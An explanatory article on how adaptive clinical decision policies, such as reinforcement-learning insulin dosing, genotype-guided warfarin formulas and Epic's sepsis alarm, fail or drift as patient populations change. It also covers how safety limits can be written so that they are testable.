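# Keeping adaptive clinical decision policies within safety limits as patient populations shift

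## What an adaptive clinical policy is and how patient populations change

An adaptive clinical decision policy is software that recommends or sets treatment using a rule learned from patient data, which may change as new data arrive. Researchers have built such policies for insulin, blood thinners, the fluids and blood-pressure drugs used in sepsis, and the assignment of patients to the arms of a clinical trial. Before a hospital relies on a policy, its developers try to show that it keeps some harm, such as dangerously low blood glucose, below an agreed limit. They can only show this for the patients they have studied. Later patients may be older, a ward may start measuring less often, or a new drug may alter the effect of a given dose. These changes can cause a policy that once met its limit to exceed it, even if the software stays the same.

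Insulin dosing in hospital is a convenient example because insulin's effect, lower blood glucose, can be measured within hours. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which is associated with more infections and longer stays, while too much causes hypoglycaemia, which can lead to confusion, seizures and death. Doctors commonly aim for 70 to 180 mg/dL and call the share of time a patient spends there "time in range". Because insulin needs vary greatly between patients, someone has to adjust the dose every day. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) built RL-DITR, a policy for making these adjustments, from the records of 12,981 inpatients in Shanghai.

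### State, action, reward and policy

The state is the information available about the patient when a decision is made. In RL-DITR, it is a summary of diagnoses, symptoms, laboratory results, drugs and past glucose readings, sorted into seven daily time slots from before breakfast to bedtime. The action is an insulin dose between 1 and 40 units. The reward is a score for what happens next. The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action. Training searches for the policy that produces the most reward.

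The reward encodes the designers' idea of good care. Wang and colleagues scored each glucose reading from −1 to 1 with a published risk function. Any reading below 70 mg/dL scores −1. A higher reading G scores 1 − 10f²/7.75, with a floor at −1. Frost and Harris (2026), in *Insulin4RL*, a public dataset of insulin decisions in intensive care, give f as 1.509 × [(ln G)^1.084 − 5.381]. With this form, the score peaks at about 112 mg/dL, falls to roughly zero at 180, and reaches the floor near 219. A reading of 230 therefore scores the same as 400, and 65 the same as 35, though clinicians would not treat either pair as equal. This is one reason to state a safety limit separately, as a bound on expected harm that the policy must stay within while it maximises reward.

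Later rewards count less than earlier ones. Wang and colleagues multiplied the weight by 0.9 at each step, so with seven steps a day, a reading taken 24 hours later has a little under half the weight.

The state is also a design choice. Frost and Harris recorded 376,310 decisions in 12,209 patients. They placed a decision at every glucose measurement because they reasoned that this is when a clinician would want advice. Many earlier datasets divided the record into fixed windows, often of four hours, which in their view produces a fictional version of care. The standard mathematics also assumes that the current state and action contain everything relevant to what comes next (the Markov property). This is never quite true in a hospital, because the record holds only measurements of the body, and some of those are missing. Much of the trouble with changing populations starts with this missing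 information.

### One decision or many, from records or from patients

Suppose the software chooses only the first dose on admission, receives the next morning's glucose reading, and moves on to the next patient. This is a bandit problem, in which the software makes a single decision per patient and has to balance trying different doses against using the one that has worked best so far.

Daily titration is harder because tonight's long-acting insulin is still working tomorrow, and a low reading overnight will lead the staff to give sugar and cut the next dose. Reinforcement learning (RL) deals with such sequences of decisions. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) point out in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* that each decision affects both the patient's later health and the treatments that remain available, which makes long-term effects much harder to estimate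 than in a one-time prediction.

Standard reinforcement learning (RL) is online, meaning the learner acts, sees the result and adjusts. Experimenting this way on patients is unsafe because it could mean under-dosing them. One alternative is to train in a simulator, as in *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management*, where an insulin agent learned by trial and error. Another is offline RL, which learns only from past records.

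RL-DITR combines the two. Wang and colleagues first fitted a "patient model" that predicts the next glucose value from the state and the dose, then trained the policy on that model. They also penalised doses that differed from those the clinicians had given. The patient model's predictions were off by 2.13 mmol/L (about 38 mg/dL) on average, and by slightly more on records from an outside hospital. All the trial and error in training was therefore simulated, and the patient model's estimates of how insulin affects glucose came from people treated between January 2013 and April 2021.

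### Three meanings of "adaptive"

People use "adaptive" to mean different things. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, an October 2026 review of randomised trials, applies it both to algorithms for mealtime doses and to decision-support systems in general. When considering safety, it helps to ask exactly what changes.

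A policy can change the dose while its rule stays locked. The conventional titration table that Wang and colleagues used for comparison cuts the long-acting dose by 2 units if fasting glucose is below 80 mg/dL, leaves it unchanged from 80 to 109, and adds 2, 4 or 6 units as the reading passes 110, 140 and 180. *A Practical Guide for the Management of Steroid Induced Hyperglycaemia* relays a starting rule for COVID-19 patients on the steroid dexamethasone who have not used insulin before. They get 0.3 units per kilogram a day, or 0.15 if they are over 70 or have poor kidney function, so an 80-kilogram man gets 24 units at age 60 and 12 at age 75. A neural network can be locked in the same sense. RL-DITR's glucose predictions improved as a patient's stay went on simply because the state contained more history.

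In other systems, the developer periodically retrains or recalibrates the rule and releases a new version. The policy is locked between releases, so there is a fixed version to test. *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* counts these scheduled updates as adaptive, along with continuous learning.

According to *Technology-Enabled, Evidence-Driven, and Patient-Centered*, in continuous learning, incoming data modify the rule in real time without controlled software releases, so the rule used on Tuesday already reflects data from Monday's patients. Hatherley and Sparrow (2022), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, point out that the same patient data can produce different outputs in March and in June, and that copies of one system at two hospitals will diverge as each learns from its own patients. They also warn of "catastrophic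 forgetting", in which new learning overwrites old. For example, an insulin policy updated all winter on data from patients on steroids, who need large doses, might then give too much insulin to everyone else.

A policy is adaptive in the strict sense only if it changes through released updates or continuous learning. Regulators draw the line in much the same place. *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* quotes the US Food and Drug Administration's definition of "locked", which is that the same input always gives the same result. Locking a policy removes the risk that it will learn something wrong, but it can still go out of date as the patient population changes. Gottesman and colleagues note that a learned policy may fail in the same hospital a year later if treatment standards shift.

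### Three ways the patients change

Let x be the recorded state, a the dose and y the glucose level that follows. A patient population can change in three ways. The mix of patients may change. The way x is recorded or the care surrounding the dose may change. Or the same x and a may be followed by a different y.

The simplest population shift is a change in case mix. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, call it covariate shift when the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. RL-DITR was trained on patients in an endocrinology department who had no acute illness or surgery. Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, tested a system from the same department in a randomised trial of 149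 adults. They excluded people who had severe heart, liver or kidney disease, severe infections, or an operation during the stay. If a hospital uses such a policy on its surgical wards, it will be treating patients who were rare or absent in the training and trial data.

A change in case mix can push a policy past a safety limit even when the policy works as well as before for each type of patient. In an invented example, hypoglycaemia occurs in 2% of patients with healthy kidneys and 8% of those with kidney disease, who clear insulin slowly. If one patient in ten has kidney disease, the overall rate is 2.6%. If four in ten have it, the rate is 4.4%, which is above a limit of 4%.

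Changes in measurement and care are easier to overlook. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) describes how a change in when and what staff record can alter both the inputs and their apparent relation to outcomes, even if patients' underlying health has not changed, because the act of measuring carries information. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) lists changes in ordering habits among the common causes of failure. The supplement to this letter cites a finding that, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the timing of the order mattered more in a predictive model than the test result.

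On a ward where nurses check glucose at night only when they are worried, the mere presence of a 3 a.m. reading indicates that a patient is at risk. It no longer does once the ward introduces routine 3 a.m. checks. Changes in meals can also make an insulin policy unreliable. Wang and colleagues trained on patients who ate standard hospital food, and a policy trained on those meals will get the dose wrong if the kitchen moves dinner by two hours or families start bringing food in.

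The most dangerous change is probably in how patients respond to the same dose, which statisticians call concept shift or concept drift. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026), a paper on predicting cancer recurrence, attributes it to differing standards of care or to patient factors missing from the dataset. Insulin dosing during the COVID-19 pandemic is a clear example. After a large trial showed that the steroid dexamethasone helped patients who needed oxygen, doctors prescribed it widely. Steroids make the body resist insulin. *Insulin management in hospitalized patients with diabetes mellitus on high-dose glucocorticoids* reports that patients at one hospital needed much higher insulin doses, and that the share of patient-days with an average glucose above 300 mg/dL more than doubled.

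The steroid dose also mattered. *Hyperglycemia and insulin use in patients with COVID-19 and severe hypoxemia* compared 170 patients whom a trial had randomised to 12 mg of dexamethasone with 151 on 6 mg. Glucose above 20 mmol/L (about 360 mg/dL) occurred in 36% of the first group and 31% of the second, with an adjusted hazard ratio of 1.76. If a policy's inputs record only whether a patient is on dexamethasone, a switch from 6 mg to 12 mg changes the response to insulin but not the inputs. With the dose included, the same switch would be a change in case mix. The kind of shift therefore depends partly on what is recorded, as well as on the patients. Better records would not have helped RL-DITR here, because Wang and colleagues excluded patients on steroids, which left the policy no examples to learn from.

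### What the inputs can show

A hospital would like to detect these changes before anyone is harmed, and inputs are available before outcomes. However, *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) states formally that a shift can be detected without outcomes only if the distribution of inputs has changed, whether or not the response has changed too, so a change in the response alone would go undetected.

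| Change | Insulin example | Inputs alone | What only outcomes show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case mix | More patients with kidney disease | Visible, if the record includes kidney function | Whether the harm rate has crossed the limit |
| Measurement or care | Routine night-time glucose checks | Usually visible, as a change in the number and timing of readings | Whether the doses still suit the patients |
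| Response to the same dose | Doubled steroid dose, recorded only as "yes" | Invisible at the moment of the first dose | The change itself |

The distinction in the last row is slightly less clear for insulin, because the glucose level that follows one dose becomes an input to the next dosing decision. If patients become resistant to insulin, the glucose readings in the state will soon be higher, but higher readings could equally mean that sicker patients have arrived. Telling the two apart requires comparing the glucose that followed each dose with the glucose expected after that dose in that state.

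Outcome data also have gaps. Dolin and colleagues note that outcomes are often late, costly or missing altogether. They may also be missing for a reason, such as a clinician's decision not to order a test. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) estimated how a prediction rule trained at one hospital would perform at three others, where the outcome was known only for patients whose clinicians had ordered the relevant test. Correcting only for the different case mix, or only for the missing outcomes, could give a misleading estimate. Hypoglycaemia can also go unrecorded. Continuous sensors showed that patients on the system Ying and colleagues tested spent 3.3% of their time between 54 and 70 mg/dL, or about 48 minutes a day. The finger-prick readings that guided the doses were taken before meals and at bedtime, and could easily have missed most of this time.

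### How a policy changes its own data

Once a policy is in use, it influences the records later used to evaluate and retrain it. In the trial by Ying and colleagues, physicians adopted 752 of 760 recommendations. This suggests that they accepted the policy, but it makes later learning harder because, for almost every state, the new records show only what happened after the recommended dose. The eight exceptions are little help, since the physicians presumably had particular reasons to refuse.

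*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this goes wrong. One is the self-fulfilling prophecy. In the paper's example, a model predicts a 9% chance of survival for stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure, doctors therefore withhold an artificial lung, the patients die, and the retrained model predicts a zero chance. An insulin policy could cause a milder version of this problem. If it always gives frail patients tiny doses, their glucose runs high, and nobody can learn from the records whether a moderate dose would have been safe.

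A model's success can also distort the data used to retrain it. Suppose the policy cuts the insulin dose whenever it predicts low blood sugar, and this prevents the lows. A model carelessly retrained on those records would predict few lows for these patients and raise their doses. Including the dose in the analysis ought to prevent the mistake, but only if some similar patients received more insulin and the record is complete. Hospitals log insulin but may not log a snack a nurse gives a patient overnight. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) notes that recording such interventions is often impractical, and argues that safe updating needs current data on patients treated without the model. Those patients go without whatever benefit the model brings.

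Accuracy is also an unreliable warning sign. According to *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, a prediction model can stay accurate after deployment and still do harm, while a loss of discrimination, the ability to tell high-risk from low-risk patients, may mean the model is helping. For an insulin policy, it is safer to count harms directly.

Statisticians call it performativity when decisions informed by predictions change the process that generates the data. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, stress that errors in an early model affect the data that follow and so carry over into later updates. How fast that happens depends on the kind of policy. A locked policy never retrains on its own results, though they still affect any evaluation of it. A policy that learns continuously can pass on errors every day,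 whereas one updated through releases can pass them on once per release, and someone can examine the data in between.

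## Recognising how a shift causes harm: documented failures

Warfarin, a common blood thinner, is hard to dose for much the same reasons as insulin. Patients' needs vary widely, and too little lets clots form while too much causes bleeding. Doctors monitor its effect using the international normalised ratio (INR), a measure of how slowly the blood clots, and usually aim for a value between 2 and 3.

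Two genes account for part of the difference in how much warfarin patients need. CYP2C9 codes for an enzyme that clears warfarin from the body, and VKORC1 codes for the protein that warfarin blocks. Several research groups therefore wrote formulas that predict a patient's dose from these genes, age, body size and other drugs. One of these formulas is probably the best-documented example of a dosing rule that worked acceptably on average but badly for one group.

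### A warfarin rule that left out some variants

In *A Pharmacogenetic versus a Clinical Algorithm for Warfarin Dosing*, Kimmel, French and colleagues (2013) report COAG, a double-blind trial that randomised 1,015 people starting warfarin at 18 US centres to one of two dosing formulas. One formula used only clinical information. The other also used three genetic variants, CYP2C9\*2, CYP2C9\*3 and one in VKORC1. The formulas set the dose for the first five days, after which both groups had the same percentage dose adjustments whenever their INR was off target.

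Over four weeks the two groups spent almost the same share of time in range, 45.2% with genotype and 45.4% without. Among Black patients, however, the figures were 35.2% and 43.5%, an adjusted difference of −8.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −15.0 to −2.0). Among everyone else they were 48.8% and 46.1%, a gain of 2.8 points that could easily be due to chance. Black patients made up 255 of the 955 people analysed (27%), so their 8.3-point loss almost exactly cancelled the 2.8-point gain among the other 73%.

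Black patients on the genotype formula were also more likely to have an INR above the range, and took longer to reach the range. Kimmel and colleagues found no significant difference between the two arms in bleeding or clots, but they had not enrolled enough people to detect one. COAG therefore documents poorer control of a dangerous drug, but not injuries. The investigators also conceded that the racial difference could be due to chance, though they had planned the comparison in advance and expected a difference.

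The likely explanation is that COAG tested for too few genetic variants. It left out some versions of CYP2C9 that slow the clearance of warfarin and occur mainly in people of African ancestry. A patient who carries one of these, and none of the tested ones, has the same recorded genotype as someone who clears warfarin normally, and so gets the same dose. Drozda, Wong and colleagues (2015), in *Poor warfarin dose prediction with pharmacogenetic algorithms that exclude genotypes*, compared predicted with actual doses in 274 African Americans taking warfarin. One formula used in trials overshot by a median of 2.2 mg a day in carriers of a CYP2C9 variant, 1.2 mg in people with one copy of a variant called rs12777823, and 2.0 mg in people with two. These are large errors for a drug whose standard starting dose is about 5 mg. Adjusting the formula for the missing variants improved its predictions.

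*Warfarin Dosing in Patients With CYP2C9\*5 Variant Alleles* (Lindley, Limdi and colleagues, 2022) later measured the effect of one of the omitted variants in 2,298 patients. The variant was present in 2.3% of Black patients and 0.07% of White patients, and formulas that ignored it overestimated carriers' doses by 30%. A variant this rare cannot by itself lower a group's average by eight points, so the other omitted variants would have to explain most of the gap. Both studies measured errors in predicted dose, not time in range, so the link to COAG is an inference, but the direction fits because both the doses and the INRs were too high.

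Earlier trials of genotype-guided dosing had enrolled three Black patients in total, so for the clinic, COAG brought a change in case mix. But because the formula did not record the missing variants, the shift was also a change in response to treatment, like the unrecorded doubling of a steroid dose. Both of COAG's formulas already included race, but this did not solve the problem because the two categories, Black and non-Black, cannot distinguish carriers of the variants from non-carriers.

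The mix of patients can also determine whether such a rule appears to work. According to *Ethnic Diversity and Warfarin Pharmacogenomics*, genotype-guided dosing raised time in range by 3.4 points in the later GIFT trial, in which 6% of patients were Black. Based on COAG's subgroup figures, the expected gain for that mix would be about 2 points. For the European trial EU-PACT, *Pharmacogenetics in the Treatment of Cardiovascular Diseases* reports 67.4% of time in range with genotype and 60.3% without. Ancestry is only one possible reason the trials disagree. *Warfarin dosing strategies evolution and its progress* notes that EU-PACT, whose patients were 98% white, compared the genotype formula with a fixed dose rather than a clinical formula. GIFT used genotype for eleven days instead of five, tested an additional gene, and enrolled people having a hip or knee replaced.

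Guideline writers responded to COAG by advising clinicians to ignore genotype in patients of African ancestry unless the laboratory has tested for the variants that matter for these patients. This advice may not suit other populations. *Machine Learning for Prediction of Stable Warfarin Dose in US Latinos* found that a standard clinical formula, which uses no genetic data, did poorly for Latino patients who reported Black race. It suggests that ignoring genotype might lead to overdoses in this group, perhaps because its members have a lower proportion of African ancestry than COAG's African American patients did. The subgroups were small, so the study points to a possible risk but doesn't establish it.

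The clinicians in COAG had little chance of noticing the problem. Capsules hid the dose, and clinicians learned only its percentage change at each INR measurement. They could ask for an override, but did so for only 3.9% of doses in the genotype group and 3.6% in the other group, with no difference by race. The investigators found the problem because they had stratified the randomisation by race and planned a separate analysis.

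### A sepsis alarm that did worse than its maker reported

The most widely discussed failure in hospital AI involves the Epic Sepsis Model, a prediction model sold by the medical-records company Epic Systems. Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection, and patients do better if treatment starts early. The model gives each hospital patient a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and staff get an alert if the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen. The model doesn't recommend a drug or dose, but an alert combined with the hospital's instructions for responding to it amounts to a crude treatment policy, and a bad policy can lead to needless or late antibiotics.

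Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model on records of nearly 40,000 hospitalisations at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019. They measured the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a patient with the condition gets a higher score than a patient without it. Random scoring gives 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers got 0.63. The model raised an alert for 18% of hospitalised patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. After an alert, a patient had a 12% chance of developing sepsis during the rest of the stay.

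The gap probably arose mainly because Epic tested its model against an unsuitable definition of sepsis, rather than because the patients differed. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, on two choices Epic made in development. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently. It also dated the onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh's team used a definition closer to the official one and discarded scores that came after clinicians had acted. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. This kind of problem can occur without any shift in the patient population.

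The model's performance also varied between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled studies of the first version covering 922,754 cases and found an AUROC of 0.65. The heterogeneity index was 99.7%, meaning that almost none of the variation between results was due to chance. Some of the variation follows case mix. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes worse performance at the centres where a sepsis alarm would be most useful, which were those with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients.

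A further study, of 77,000 adults at the same hospital, suggests why the model might be fragile. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) explains that the model appears accurate when researchers include scores calculated after patients have had tests or treatments for sepsis, when a clinician already suspects sepsis. A score that depends on clinicians' orders is vulnerable to any change in ordering habits, and a treatment policy trained on the same records would be too.

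### The same alarm when COVID-19 arrived

Nurses at the University of Michigan complained that its sepsis model produced too many alerts, and the hospital turned the alerts off in April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later checked the complaint against the model's scores at Michigan and three other health systems. They aligned each hospital's data to its first COVID-19 case, used an alert threshold of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

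Three weeks before the first case, 953 of 10,159 patients (9%) triggered an alert on a given day. Three weeks after it, 1,363 of 6,634 (21%) did. Part of the rise came from hospitals cancelling elective surgery, which removed their healthiest patients. If the number of alerts had stayed at 953, the smaller patient count alone would have raised the share to 14%. The rest of the increase came from a 43% rise in the number of alerts.

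Researchers disagree about what those alerts meant. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson and colleagues call them spurious and argue that the pandemic changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. That would be a change in response, because the same recorded signs now had a different cause. The count across 24 hospitals cannot show whether the alerts were spurious, because Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. They note that more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died, so many alerts may have identified people who were deteriorating. If so, the shift was in case mix and the scores were still informative, but the staff's response no longer fitted because hospitals had built their sepsis routines around bacterial infection.

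The distinction hardly mattered to the hospital in the short run. It had fewer patients, more alerts and overstretched nurses, and its AI governing committee decided to stop the alerts. Michigan had resumed live alerts with the first version by the time it moved to the second in late 2024.

The Michigan case is good evidence that a locked rule can start behaving very differently within weeks of a change in its patients. It does not show how a policy that chooses fluids or drugs would have behaved, and neither publication reports that a patient came to harm. The failure was also conspicuous, because an overactive alarm interrupts people and they complain. A dosing policy that drifts produces a slightly wrong number that looks like all the others, as the overrides in COAG suggest, so a hospital should expect fewer complaints from its staff when such a policy fails than Michigan got about its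 alarm.

Most shifts are much slower than a pandemic. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a different sepsis model, trained on intensive care records from 2008 to 2010, on patients admitted between 2017 and 2019. For every 100 of these later patients, of whom about 11 would have sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had on patients from the training period. Ward staff would not notice a decline of that size spread over most of a decade.

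It is hard to predict which changes will matter. Finlayson and colleagues list a switch to high-sensitivity troponin, a blood test for heart damage, among their examples of shift. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025) detected no shift at two hospitals that made this switch, but found that changes in how often another hospital ordered two other blood tests did produce one. It also found that models transferred well from academic to community hospitals but not in the other direction.

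### The second version

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and Epic can tune it to each hospital's past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, using scores produced in live use. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, a real improvement on the old version's 0.65 to 0.84 for the same patients. Most of the improvement remained when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had begun to act, which gave 0.80 to 0.90.

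All four health systems had tuned the model to correct for local differences, but its performance still varied between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. Michigan would have missed many more cases if it had used Emory's threshold. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The model did worst at the two specialist referral centres, whose patients were sicker and more often developed sepsis late in their stay.

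Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated the untuned model in three hospitals around Boston while its scores were hidden from staff. They calculated its accuracy over 31,951 hospitalisations in two ways. The usual method uses each patient's highest score, taken from the eight hours before sepsis for those who developed it and from the entire stay for everyone else. This gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. The second method judged the model hour by hour, based on whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

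The usual evaluation method overstates performance because it ignores false alarms from earlier in the stays of patients who later developed sepsis. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home quickly, which leaves less time for false alarms. Many hospitals silence repeat alerts for a few hours to avoid overloading staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, barely better than chance, probably because early false alarms silenced later true ones.

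Other hospitals have had better results with the stricter method. In the four-system study, judging each score over the next 12 hours gave 0.75 to 0.85, so tuning, or some difference in patients or method, may affect results considerably. The choice of evaluation method also matters for treatment policies. An insulin policy issues several doses a day, and an evaluation that keeps only one number per patient can miss bad doses.

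A change in case mix alone could also make the alarm go off too often. In the Boston data, among patients who never developed sepsis, 32% of those over 69 triggered an alert at some point, compared with fewer than 1% of those under 34. A hospital that closed its maternity unit and opened a geriatric ward would therefore have more false alarms.

### A treatment policy moved across the Atlantic

There is much less to report about learned treatment policies because few have reached patients. *Transatlantic transferability of a new reinforcement learning model* (2021) comes closest to testing transfer. Roggeveen and colleagues trained a policy for giving fluids and blood-pressure drugs in sepsis on American intensive care records, then applied it to records from Amsterdam. The patients and the doctors' habits differed markedly between the two datasets.

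The researchers estimated that the policy would have done better than the doctors in both places, but it was not used to treat any patients in either country. They used off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a policy would have performed from records of patients treated in some other way. Such an estimate is weakest where the policy and the doctors differ most, because few or no patients in the records received the treatment the policy recommends. The result is therefore consistent with a policy that transfers well, but also with one that would have harmed some Dutch patients in ways that could not be detected from their records.

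### Who finds these failures, and what goes uncounted

Trial investigators, nurses and academic researchers reported the failures above, and all of them worked at institutions with unusual resources. Michigan had its own sepsis researchers, a committee with the authority to switch a model off, and nurses whose complaints reached that committee. Alert rates rose at most of the larger hospitals among the 24, but Michigan is the only one identified in the count as having paused its alerts.

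Most recalls address faults other than those caused by population shift. In 2023 Insulet, a maker of insulin pumps, issued a correction for its Omnipod 5 phone app because the dose calculator could drop a leading decimal point, so that .2 units became 2. An engineer can reproduce and repair a programming error like this, but after a population shift there may be no such error to find. The software works as it did when the regulator cleared it, and a doctor who sees one patient with low blood glucose has no particular reason to suspect the dosing rule, much less a change in the ward's patients. The harm becomes visible only when someone compares rates of low blood glucose across many patients.

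Few people make that comparison. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, cite a review of AI for heart patients in intensive care in which about three-quarters of the studies did not test the AI at an outside hospital. In another review, of 95 studies on mechanical ventilation, 88% were retrospective, single-centre studies. Hospitals also commonly install sepsis models without checking them locally. Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, warns that a model's decline at a new hospital can go unnoticed for months. Hospitals may also keep using an old version after problems with it are reported. Epic's figures for August 2025 show its second sepsis model in 731 hospitals, but more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first.

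Even a hospital that does count sepsis cases may miscount them. The onset of sepsis is hard to date. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study in which trained reviewers agreed on the starting time in only 36% of cases. Payment rules have encouraged hospitals to record the diagnosis more often, so its recorded frequency can rise with no change in patients. The definition used in the four-system study also requires that someone ordered both a culture and antibiotics, so the model's worst failures, the cases that both the alarm and the staff missed, were left out of its error rate. False alerts can also make the alarm look more accurate than it is, since they may prompt a doctor to order the tests and drugs that later label the patient as septic. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version went live, which suggests that this effect was small in their hospitals.

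The second version is unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the four-system study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases.

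## Writing the safety limit so that it can be tested

A safety limit can't be tested until its terms are defined. Testing the rule "the policy must not cause dangerous hypoglycaemia" requires deciding which glucose readings are dangerous, when to attribute a low reading to the policy, and how many such readings to allow. The definitions chosen can change the result. Epic's first sepsis model, for example, looked good under one definition of sepsis and poor under another.

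Safety engineers have a routine for turning a hazard into a testable requirement. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) adapted it to machine learning in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. The first two of its six stages produce the limit. Developers start with a hazard and work out how the software's output could contribute to it, allowing for any person who checks that output. They then write a requirement without mentioning any algorithm and translate it into something they can measure. In the guidance's driving example, the requirement to identify pedestrians "in their correct position" becomes a rule that the box the software draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger than the smallest box that contains the whole person.

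A written requirement can leave out some of what people intended. Hawkins and colleagues call this difference the "semantic gap". They also say that developers must get the acceptable level of risk from a source outside the model, such as the performance of an existing system, a published standard, or the views of experts and users.

AMLAS deals mainly with models trained on labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) extends it to reinforcement learning, where developers have to judge safety over a sequence of actions. Its example of a delivery vehicle shows how easily a limit can become ambiguous. The hazard analysis found that a total of about 20 time steps in unsafe zones could put the cargo at substantial risk, but the written requirement is that the vehicle will not be in an unsafe zone for longer than 20 steps.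 A vehicle that spends 15 steps in each of three zones passes if each zone is counted separately and fails if the steps are added together. "No more than an hour below 54 mg/dL" has the same defect, because it could mean an hour per episode, per day or per stay.

### Four hazards in treating sepsis

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician. This policy, trained on intensive care records, recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. Experts disagree about the right doses, and no simulator is good enough to find the safe ones, so the researchers used clinical opinion and the literature to define four decisions that looked plainly hazardous, covering too little and too much of each treatment.

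They counted these decisions at 984,269 decision points in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records. In the table, MAP is mean arterial pressure, the average blood pressure over a heartbeat. CVP is central venous pressure, which is measured near the heart. It roughly indicates how much fluid is in the circulation. Both are in mm Hg.

| Scenario | Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | Times the condition arose | Times clinicians made the decision |
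|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | MAP below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B | MAP above 95 | Highest vasopressor dose, above 0.65 µg/kg a minute | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | MAP 55 or below and CVP 5 or below | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| D | MAP 75 or above, CVP 15 or above, and more than 10 litres of fluid accumulated | Highest fluid rate, above 240 mL an hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

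The original AI Clinician made fewer hazardous choices than the clinicians in scenarios A, B and D, but the difference in scenario C was not statistically significant. Festor and colleagues then retrained it, subtracting 30 points from the reward whenever a decision in the records matched one of the scenarios. They found by trial and error that 30 points were needed to change the policy's behaviour.

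Clinicians made 21,489 hazardous decisions in total, or 2.2% of all decision points. The counts in the table add up to slightly more, presumably because one decision can fit two scenarios. The original policy chose a hazardous option 20,079 times. The retrained policy did so 18,929 times, which is 12% fewer than the clinicians. The policy's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90 after retraining, though some drop was inevitable because the new score included the penalties.

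The thresholds are disputed, as Festor and colleagues acknowledge. They repeated their comparison of the original policy with clinicians over a range of blood pressures, but the choice of thresholds still determines which patients the limit protects. The international guideline from the Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026) recommends an initial MAP target of 65 and suggests, with low certainty, 60 to 65 for patients aged 65 or older. A patient left untreated at a MAP of 58 is below both targets but does not count under scenario A. A vasopressor dose just under the highest band does not count under scenario B, even at a MAP of 110. Some patients with brain injuries need high blood pressure, so correct treatment can also count as hazardous under scenario B.

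The records also omit the reasons for decisions. According to the table, clinicians gave little or no treatment in more than half of the cases where MAP was below 55. Probably not all of these were mistakes. Festor and colleagues found that the untreated patients tended to be less ill in other respects, with lower organ-failure scores and lower lactate (a blood marker of poor circulation), so their doctors may have chosen to tolerate the low pressure. Some were probably dying patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment, although the researchers had tried to exclude them. The fluid total in scenario D is also uncertain, because electronic records cannot capture fluid lost through the skin and breath, as Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) note in *Artificial intelligence in health care*. If many of the clinicians' "hazardous" decisions were justified, the comparison overstates how safe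 the AI Clinician is relative to clinicians, and the retraining penalised some good care.

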